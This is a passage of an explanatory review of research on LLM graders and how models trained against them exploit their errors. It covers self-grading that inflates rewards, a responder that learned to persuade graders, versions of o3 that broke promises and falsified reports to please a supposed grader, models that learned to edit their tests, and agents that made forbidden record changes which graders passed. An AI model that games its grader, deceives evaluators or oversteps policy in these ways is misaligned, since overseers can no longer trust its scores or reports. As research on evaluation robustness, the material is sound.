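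Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, so hiding that information would do little to fix the problem. Anthropic's test measures the effect of labels and the medical study measures a preference for the answers themselves, so a grader could pass the first and still favour its own answers in the second. Labels can also bias a grader in either direction, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates.

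A more detailed rubric may not help much. Removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference in the medical study, which cites *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) as evidence that the bias persists even with fully objective rubrics. Comparison with outside graders is also limited, because they may all mark down a good answer that only its author rates as good.

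The preference can extend to related models. Every grader in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, favoured its own outputs to some degree, though GPT-4o showed relatively little bias. Among the Qwen models, nine of 12 pairings showed a preference for the related model's outputs. If each pairing were a coin toss, at least nine would show this preference about 7% of the time, so that count alone is weak evidence of a family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) is better suited to testing for one, because its graders never score their own outputs and it measures how much of any family preference disappears after accounting for how predictable the text is to each grader.

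*The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, on roughly 3,600 decisions across three studies. In the code-review study, neither agent rated its own company's code more favourably. This differs from the medical result, so a developer would need to test for self-preference on the kind of work its grader will judge.

The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, list an automated behavioural audit but no separate section on self-preference. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* notes that the preceding Opus model's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This could happen even if the graders did not favour Claude.

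## Models trained against a grader

The experiments on stakes kept the graded outputs the same and changed what the grader knew. In training, the grader usually stays the same while the responder changes with every update. Each update moves the responder part of the way toward its best response, the game theory term for the strategy that earns a player the most given what the others do. If the grader never changes, repeated updates move the responder toward whatever the grader scores highest, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

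The score alone doesn't reveal which kind of output the responder is learning to produce. In the first worked example, half of the outputs were good and the grader read 80% of outputs correctly, so it passed half of them. Suppose training raises the pass rate to 56%. The responder may now produce 60% good outputs instead of 50%. Or it may still produce 50%, but write bad outputs that pass 32% of the time instead of 20%. Both changes bring the same reward. With θ for the share of good outputs, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ for the grader's accuracy on good and bad ones, the pass rate exceeds θ by

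(1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) − θ(1 − *q*₁).

The first term counts the bad outputs that pass. A responder that is often wrong can therefore gain the most by making its errors look right.

### A model that sets its own reward

In the extreme case, the responder is also the grader. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had a model write an answer, grade it from 0 to 1, and receive that grade as its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage.

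A model whose reward is the grade it gives itself earns more by always giving the top grade, 1, than by grading honestly. Suppose an honest grade brings at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1 because the model's answers are imperfect, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, also below 1. A model that always gives itself 1 earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any behaviour can earn. A model that grades honestly once and then does as well as possible earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, so the top grade is better at every step for any γ below 1.

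The argument applies only to the grade. A careful answer and a nonsensical one receive the same reward if both are graded 1, so the reward doesn't favor either doing the task or abandoning it.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the first, the model's own grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external score. In the third, its reward also came from the external score, and it did not grade itself.

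On summaries, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. When the external score was the reward, it was about 0.20. Grade inflation on summaries, the average grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so roughly 0.37 of the inflation comes from the link between grade and reward. The external score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can score low because it uses different words, so some of the remaining 0.55 may reflect a mismatch between the two scales rather than overconfidence.

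Grade inflation was much smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong, at about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral-7B still answered 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades, which is consistent with the point that the reward does not depend on the answer. The low score on Llama's summaries may be a side effect of the method. Each update combined the answer and the grade, so it reinforced whatever summary came before a high grade.

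Few developers would let a model write down its own reward so directly, but weaker forms of self-grading are common. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. In 34 of them, the feedback that guided changes included a model-based grader's judgment, and in 20 of those it included the system's own. These counts are approximate because an AI assistant did the first round of coding and made more errors than the human coder.

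### Passing more answers without getting more right

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite as a warning, tests a more realistic arrangement in which the model must judge whether each answer is correct. Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both responder and grader on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

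A hidden check compared final answers with the answer key and was not used in training. Zhou also made the responder answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%, although the same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason.

Training raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8% over 1,319 test questions and three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The grader was already poor before training, when it passed 65% of wrong answers. The gap between pass rate and accuracy started at about 51 points, and training added about 23, bringing it to 73.5. The increase came from changes in the answers, since the share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 65% to 89% on a subset of 128 questions when the original model was frozen as the grader.

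In a control run, Zhou kept the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The grader's verdicts, not the training method, therefore probably caused the inflation.

The effect was much smaller where the responder was usually right. On a variant of the maths problems where the responder could reason, its accuracy was 84%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 8.6 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 89% and the pass rate stayed slightly below it. The gap cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhou proves this bound and calls it falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it. It is more informative that the gap reached 73.5 of a possible 79 points when accuracy was 21%.

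The outcome also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as responder and grader, pass rates rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. Selection can have the same effect without any training. When a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and chose the one it judged best, the gap between its verdicts and the results of hidden tests grew from 20 points to 59. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

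Graders that are fixed programs have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues describe a robot whose evaluator accepted any position within a spherical boundary. The robot learned to stop exactly on the boundary and did not complete its target task in any of 123 rounds.

### Other graders and a panel of three

A different grader would reject answers that exploited a quirk of one grader, so Zhou had other models grade the answers of the responder trained on its own verdicts. The table shows one of the three runs. The panel passes an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accept it.

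| Grader | Wrong answers passed, before training | Wrong answers passed, after | Pass-rate gap between right and wrong answers, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

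Every grader lost much or most of its ability to separate right from wrong answers, although the responder had trained against only one of them. Llama's pass rate rose 9 points on wrong answers and fell about 10 points on right ones, so training seems to have changed the style of right answers in a way that Llama marked down.

The panel held up best in this run. Averaged over all three runs, it passed 65% of wrong answers after training. The shared errors behind this rate resemble those of the nine-grader panel in Kohli's study, but some were new. After training, all three graders accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

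Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help. The share of wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%, and the share passed by Qwen3-14B, a grader not used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%. To satisfy three graders at once, the responder apparently had to find errors that graders in general accept.

The grader still passed 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution and reject if unsure. It passed only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the responder's answer. A grader that reaches its own answer independently can pass a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so its error rate on the problem limits how often this can happen, here to about 7%.

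Zhou also trained with this procedure, in which the grader solves each problem without seeing the responder's answer. None of about 380 wrong answers passed, so the score no longer rewarded errors. But accuracy stayed flat, because a more reliable reward did not make the responder better at solving problems without reasoning.

The remedy works because this grader is much better at the task than the responder, which the experiment had handicapped. The grader serves as an answer key that is right 93% of the time. On the coding problems, having an 8-billion-parameter grader commit to a solution first reduced its gap from 38 points to 23. The same step raised the gap from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, which mostly wrote wrong programs. The procedure also requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or most advice.

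### Graders that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests whether graders that reason at length before scoring are harder to fool on open-ended work. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the trusted grader and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller graders gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the large model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each grader then supplied the reward for training three responder models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

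Nearly all the responders ended up with close to full marks from the grader they trained against, but the large model's ratings of them varied much more.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with the large model before responder training | Large model's scores for the responders |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| The same, with rubrics written by the large model | 89.7 | Same pattern |
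| 4 billion, with reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
| 8 billion, with reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |
| 8 billion, with reasoning, but never shown the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | Did not reach high levels |

Agreement, measured on a scale where 100 is perfect, did not predict which graders would hold up when models were trained against them. The 4-billion-parameter grader had the lowest agreement in the table and still led to high scores. Graders that wrote about 980 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before scoring led to better-rated responders than those that wrote about 200 or 43. Using a larger grader without reasoning only delayed the collapse.

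Despite these numbers, reasoning did not solve the problem. When the researchers read 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B responder trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, they found the same deceptive pattern throughout. The responder had learned to persuade graders to give high marks rather than to write better answers. Its score from the large model had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as one would expect if it had found a method that worked. The large model still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

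The deception also worked on a grader that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public test graded by GPT-4.1, this small responder scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the test's hard prompts. A Llama responder trained with a reasoning grader that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. The other two responders did not score as high on this test.

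A small reasoning grader that learns from the large model's reasoning may miss the same flaws. Outputs that fool the small grader would then also fool the large one, which would explain why training against graders that never saw this reasoning led to worse scores. Under this reading, the experiment measures how closely the small grader copies the large one, and high marks from either are weak evidence of quality.

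### Letting the grader learn

A developer who finds that a responder exploits a grader's errors can retrain the grader to recognise them. Whether this helps depends partly on which side adapts to the other. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which a grader, the verifier, tries to reach the right answer, while a more powerful responder, the prover, tries to persuade it of a particular answer, right or wrong. The paper compares versions in which both choose at once with versions in which one chooses first, and proves that only some have the equilibria a designer wants.

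A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose 60% of a responder's claims are true. The responder earns 1 point whenever the grader accepts a claim, and the grader earns 1 point for each correct verdict. The responder can attach a proof, which exists only for true claims and which the grader can check without error or effort.

| Who commits first | What happens | Claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
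|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | It accepts only proven claims, so the responder attaches every proof it can | 60% | 100% |
| Responder | It never attaches a proof, so the grader does best by accepting everything | 100% | 60% |

If neither the grader nor the responder commits to a strategy first, both outcomes are equilibria. Two models that start in the second outcome have no incentive to change strategy alone, because a grader that began demanding proofs would reject everything and be right only 40% of the time, and a responder that began supplying them would gain nothing.

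Retraining a grader on the outputs a responder already produces resembles the second row, because the grader adapts to a strategy already in place. For the grader to lead, the developer must choose the grader by how well it performs after responders have adapted to it. The developer can approximate this by training a responder specifically to fool the grader and showing the grader the results.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models against a grader on grade-school maths. They alternated between training small graders to predict whether solutions were correct and training larger responders against them. Helpful responders earned rewards for correct solutions that the grader accepted, and misleading responders for wrong solutions that it accepted. Over the rounds, the helpful responder became more accurate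 and the grader became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful responder's work, but worse at judging the misleading responder's. The procedure therefore improved the grader by training it against a model that also became better at deceiving people, and it relied on known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

Later systems that train both the model and its grader have kept some outside source of truth. The solver-auditor experiment of Agarwal and colleagues used program tests, and DeepSeekMath-V2 started from proofs that experts had scored. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, extend the idea to systems that improve by rewriting their own code. A search program edits the code that controls how the language model writes or grades proofs and keeps the versions that score well,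 while the model's weights stay fixed.

The search runs in stages. During each stage, one fixed grader scores all the provers, while rival graders compete on a separate set of proofs that people have graded. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current grader only if it does better on those proofs. The search then deletes every score that depended on the old grader and re-scores earlier provers as needed. The responders therefore adapt to a committed grader, as in the first row of the table, but the search chooses the next grader using human grades rather than success against adapted responders.

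Three model-based graders, including the one that had evolved alongside the prover, scored the finished provers on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Prover | Mean score, all three graders | Mean score without the co-evolved grader | Full marks, all three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Evolved against a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Evolved with a changing grader | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

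The evolved prover scores higher than the human-designed prover only when the average includes the grader it evolved with. If the three graders count equally, these averages imply that the co-evolved grader gave the evolved prover about 4.9 and the human-designed prover about 4.1, while the other two graders rated them almost the same. This pattern is what we would expect if the evolved prover had adapted to one grader's preferences, but the test is too small to confirm that. The standard errors are about 0.4, and the percentages correspond to 60 gradings, or 20 proofs graded three times each.

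The comparison with a fixed grader is also less favourable to the changing-grader system than the table suggests. The best prover appeared after 88 million tokens of search, while the one evolved against a fixed grader appeared after 21.5 million. The best all-round version of the changing-grader system appeared after 38 million tokens and scored 3.73, the same as the fixed-grader prover. Iacob and colleagues report that the fixed-grader search had stopped improving by then, so extra tokens might not have helped it.

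Results that do not depend on a model-based grader's scores are better evidence for the method. The co-evolved grader matched human grades more closely than the other graders, and the search found it at a third of the cost. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with executable tests, a coder that evolved with a changing code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one that evolved without it.

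Iacob and colleagues also built a counterpart to the misleading prover. A paper reviewer from the fixed-grader search had accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the machine-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted machine-written and human-written papers at similar rates. But nobody had established that the collected papers were bad, whereas the misleading solutions in OpenAI's experiment were known to be wrong. The reward may have taught the reviewer to judge machine-written text harshly whatever its quality.

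In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the system changed its own grader, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 studies reported no fixed outside reference to check the changes against.

### Behaviour that follows beliefs about the grader

Some models may act on what they believe the grader rewards, rather than just repeat what scored well in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves the same way as one trying to do what the developers want.

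Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believes about their preferences. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

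The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. Stating the preferences in a prompt was also unreliable, because some models recognised the set-up as a test and chose the answer they predicted would look best.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its coding work only by breaking the promise.

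| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the second-to-last column, the documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the late version still mostly kept its promise. It followed the supposed grader in both conditions. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not create the dishonesty. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern, with a small difference early in training and a large one late.

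Tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and four versions of o3, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, though the increase was clear on only some sets. Its preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed little.

Training that rewarded cheating had a stronger effect. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that scored them. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had apparently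 learned something broader than how to edit them.

A reward-seeking model resembles the calculating player in the theorems more closely than the learned graders and responders in the earlier sections do. An ordinary responder needs many training updates to adapt to a new grader, while a reward-seeker could adapt as soon as it learned what that grader rewards. Announced spot checks could therefore work without long training. But the model would behave well only if it believed that a grader was present and rewarded good behaviour.

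Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models that they had trained to favour a known party. The method identified that party in most cases, but a model trained to favour users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which they attribute to weak training. The evidence on how reward-seeking develops comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Some documents may be more convincing than others, which could bias the comparison between parties but would not easily explain a change between early and late versions of the same model. A null result would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the documents during longer tasks, and a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

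## Whether agreement with humans shows resistance to gaming

Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ratings of the same outputs. High agreement on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how well the grader judges outputs written to score well. The measured error rate is an average over the validation sample, and a responder trying to game the grader will produce a different mix of outputs.

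Suppose a grader passes 5% of ordinary bad answers but 60% of one rare kind, such as answers that cite an invented source. If one bad answer in 200 is of the rare kind, the grader passes 5.3% of bad answers overall. A validation sample of 200 bad answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind, and a developer who found one or two would have little reason to study them separately.

Suppose a responder trains on problems it cannot solve, so all its answers are bad. In each round, it imitates the answers that passed in the previous round. An answer of the rare kind is 12 times as likely to pass as an ordinary one, so the odds of producing the rare kind rise twelvefold each round.

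| Round of training | Share of answers of the rare kind | Bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |

The grader grades each kind of answer exactly as it did before, and the original measurement was correct for the original answers. Collecting more human ratings of ordinary answers would make the 5.3% figure more precise but would not reveal the 54% figure to the developer.

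### Two kinds of alignment

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test resistance to gaming separately from agreement with humans in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They study metrics that score a text by comparing it with a reference text for the same task. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings of ordinary texts. It is strategically aligned if its average score falls when a change removes relevant information and does not rise when a change adds no relevant information.

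This gives two further tests. The first checks that the score falls when the researchers degrade a text, for example by deleting every other sentence, compressing it to a tenth of its length, or swapping in a response to a different task. The second checks that the score does not rise when they manipulate the text without adding content, by rephrasing it, appending empty filler, making its opinions more positive or negative, hedging every claim, or stating every claim in its most extreme form.

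Xu and colleagues ran these tests on peer review, summarisation and question answering. They compared direct grading by language models with metrics that estimate mutual information, or how much one text reveals about another.

### Why padding does not add mutual information

Suppose references report equally often that a drug trial succeeded or failed, and a summary reports the same result as its reference 80% of the time. The two texts both say "succeeded" in 40% of cases and both say "failed" in another 40%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 10%. If the summaries were unrelated to the references, each of the four combinations would occur in 25% of cases. One version of mutual information adds up the differences between the actual and the unrelated probabilities and halves the total:

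*I*(*X*; *Y*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*, *y*) − *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)| = ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

Adding the same closing paragraph to every summary changes the wording but not how often each result appears with each reference, so the value stays at 0.30. Replacing a random half of the summaries with a noncommittal text lowers it to 0.15. Qiu and colleagues' proof relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that altering a text cannot increase mutual information if whoever alters it knows nothing more about the reference than the original reveals. A rewriter who adds relevant facts can increase it, but those facts also improve the text.

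A metric can only estimate this quantity, because nobody knows the true probabilities of long texts. The existing metric GEM uses the same difference of log-probabilities as the peer-prediction score of Qiu and colleagues. The best new metric in the study splits the reference into single statements and uses a language model to check which of them the candidate text supports, then repeats this with references from other tasks. The score is the share of statements from the matching reference that the candidate supports, minus the average share for the other references.

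For example, a review that supports three of five statements in its own reference and none in an unrelated one scores 0.6. If its author adds that the paper is clearly written, and both references also say this, the shares rise to four fifths and one fifth, and the score is still 0.6.

The theorem rules out gains from altering a response only up to the error in the estimate. If the average score is within ε of the true mutual information both before and after an alteration, the alteration can raise the average score by at most 2ε, because the metric may understate the original by ε and overstate the altered version by ε. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ε may be large for manipulated texts unlike those the language model handles well, so a responder could still gain by finding text the model handles poorly.

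### Agreement and resistance measured side by side

The table compares three mutual-information metrics with direct grading by four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The correlations use the four datasets with numerical human ratings, and the other two tests use seven datasets.

| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 | Degradations that failed to lower it, of 37 |
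|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading, four models | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Mutual information, single statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

Direct grading agreed best with people but was the worst at resisting manipulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a direct grader, yet it also supplied the judgments for the two metrics that had no failures, so the choice of model does not explain the difference.

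A zero in the manipulation column can also mean that a metric is insensitive. A metric passes if its score does not rise significantly, so one that returned random numbers would usually pass. The whole-text metric missed 15 of the 37 degradations, so its zero is weaker evidence that it resists manipulation. The statement metric missed only three, so its resistance is more credible. In all three, a model had written the text from limited material, such as the question alone. References from other tasks differ in topic, so a text that merely fits the topic can still earn credit.

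Hedging every claim raised the scores of all four direct graders on every peer-review and question-answering dataset, and exaggerating every claim raised them in 19 of 20 cases. These changes push the content in opposite directions, so the graders' failures may come from rewarding the smoother prose that rewriting produces. Adding filler raised scores in seven cases, all in peer review.

But some of the rewritten texts may have been better than the originals, and the human ratings can't show whether they were, because they cover only the originals. On one medical dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote answers from the question alone, and both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini scored them more than one standard deviation above the originals. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure because Haiku had less information, but the originals were also machine-written and may have been worse.

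The manipulations were also fixed in advance, and a model trained against a metric may discover new ones. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score.

### Matching a short answer

A reference alone does not protect a grader, because the direct graders in that study had references too. A reference seems to help more when it is a short factual answer and the grader only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. This method, called answer matching, held up well in the tests in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026).

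One study took about 3,500 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two multiple-choice tests, and removed the answer options. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions in a few sentences, then again under three instructions meant to fool the grader. The first was to write 10 to 15 sentences instead of three or four, the second was to include several answers when unsure, and the third was to give the correct answer first and contradict it later. Four small grader models compared each response with the reference answer, and the manipulated responses usually scored lower than the plain ones.

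The grader was harder to fool when it gave yes-or-no verdicts than when it gave scores between 0 and 1. On at most 9.4% of GPQA questions, it failed the plain response but passed the one that gave several answers. On the continuous scale, the response with several answers scored higher than the plain one on 13% to 49% of questions, though this counts rises as small as 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B's manipulated responses had slightly higher average scores on that scale in seven of eight comparisons, so the grader did not fully resist the manipulation.

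These attacks were weak in two ways. First, the prompt for giving several answers told the responder that it did not need to be accurate. In one published example, the plain response gives certain wavelengths as one ninth of hydrogen's, while the manipulated one states only that they are shorter by a factor related to the atomic number. A grader is right to fail the manipulated response, so part of the drop in scores reflects worse answers. Second, the responders used the same instructions for every question and got no feedback on which responses passed. Khatore and colleagues leave optimised attacks to future work, and none of their three changes adds instructions to the grader. The results therefore do not rule out gaming that responders learn through training.

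A low attack success rate does not by itself show that a grader is robust. The grader Gemma-2-2B sometimes passed every response in a group of GPQA questions. An attack cannot turn a fail into a pass when there are no fails, so a grader that passes every response, good or bad, can look perfectly robust.

### Carrying error rates from one agent to another

The population of outputs can change even if no responder is trying to exploit the grader. A grader evaluates an AI agent by reading its trajectory, the record of the agent's actions on a task. Different agents produce different trajectories, so a grader may make more errors on one agent than on another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) analyzes what happens when a developer measures a grader's error rates once and reuses them for every agent.

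With *q*₁ and *q*₀ again for the grader's accuracy on successes and failures, now measured on a calibration sample, the standard correction estimates an agent's success rate from its pass rate *p* as (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1). If the agent's true success rate is θ and the grader's accuracies on this agent are really *q*₁′ and *q*₀′, then with enough data the estimate is wrong by

[θ(*q*₁′ − *q*₁) + (1 − θ)(*q*₀ − *q*₀′)]/(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

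Suppose the grader was 90% accurate on both successes and failures in calibration. It is just as accurate on agent A's work, but agent B's failures look more convincing, and the grader catches only 70% of them.

| Agent | True success rate | Pass rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 62.5% |

The correction ranks the worse agent first. This reversal occurs whenever the difference between the two agents' errors (here 12.5 points) is larger than the difference between their true success rates (here 10 points). Hiding the agents' names does not help, because the grader reacts to the trajectories. Asking the grader several times and taking the majority may not help either. If the grader is right 80% of the time on one type of trajectory and 40% of the time on another, taking the majority of three independent calls raises the first figure to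 90% but lowers the second to 35%.

Ameur and colleagues cite a warning sign from an earlier analysis of web agents, which they did not rerun. In that analysis, three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest trajectories but only 18% to 48% among the longest. This does not show that length itself caused the errors, since longer tasks may differ in other ways.

### Auditing each agent's own outputs

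Their remedy is for people to label a random sample of each agent's own trajectories. A first wave of labels shows where the grader's verdicts are least informative, and a second wave samples those trajectories more heavily. Every trajectory must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. The evaluator also predicts success for each trajectory from its features and the grader's verdict, then corrects the prediction wherever there is a human label. With *m* for the prediction, *Y* for the human label (1 or 0) and φ for the chance of selection, a labelled trajectory contributes

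*m* + (*Y* − *m*)/φ,

while an unlabelled one contributes *m*.

Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the agent failed, and the chance of selection is 10%. The trajectory contributes 0.7 nine times out of ten and 0.7 − 7 = −6.3 the other time, which averages 0. So the estimate is right on average even if both the grader and the prediction are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier.

Under the protocol, the evaluator also reports a range of possible success rates instead of one number if there is no audit and the calibration sample lacks some types of trajectory. It gives each agent a range of ranks, and treats the order of two agents as settled only when the data support it. The protocol uses confidence intervals that let the evaluator check the results repeatedly and stop at any time. In a simulation with a check after every episode, these intervals contained the true value at every check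 in 99.5% of runs, compared with 53.5% for ordinary 95% intervals.

In a simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error for each agent was under 0.3 points. Measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each type of trajectory required far more labels. With 48 types and 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the agent's trajectories belonged to a type with enough labels, and 4,800 labels raised that share to only 80%.

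Ameur and colleagues have not yet run the protocol on real agents with live graders. The protocol also treats human labels as correct, and its guarantee for continuous monitoring assumes that the agent does not change. If the agent keeps training against the grader, the evaluator needs fresh labels for each new version of the agent.

### Forbidden actions that graders passed

Real agents can make errors that a grader almost never detects. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change their records. A fixed program compared the final database with an answer key, while GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation and the agent's actions without the key.

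GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the program on only 56.2%. It passed 92% of the episodes that the program failed. The program is not always right, so two people also labelled 120 episodes. After weighting those labels to represent all the episodes, Im found that the program agreed with them about task success 82% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them 58% of the time, and a grader that passed every episode would have agreed 57% of the time.

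The most serious errors were premature commitments, in which the agent changed a record that the policy required it to leave alone. In one, an agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the polite conversation still passed. The two annotators independently identified ten such cases and agreed on an eleventh after discussion. GPT-4.1-mini passed all ten, with or without the policy document, and also passed the eleventh.

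Im then repeated the grading of the labelled episodes without shortening the transcripts, and added stronger graders.

| Grader | Premature commitments passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Program with the answer key | 0 | 9 |

The policy made the strongest grader harsher without making it more discerning. A simple rule that flagged any mismatch between whether the task called for a change to a record and whether one occurred caught all 11 premature commitments. This was guaranteed, because Im counted an error as a premature commitment only if a change had occurred when none was due. The rule also caught 13 episodes in which a required change never happened. In total, it caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators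 found any wrong decision about changing a record, while the program caught 40.

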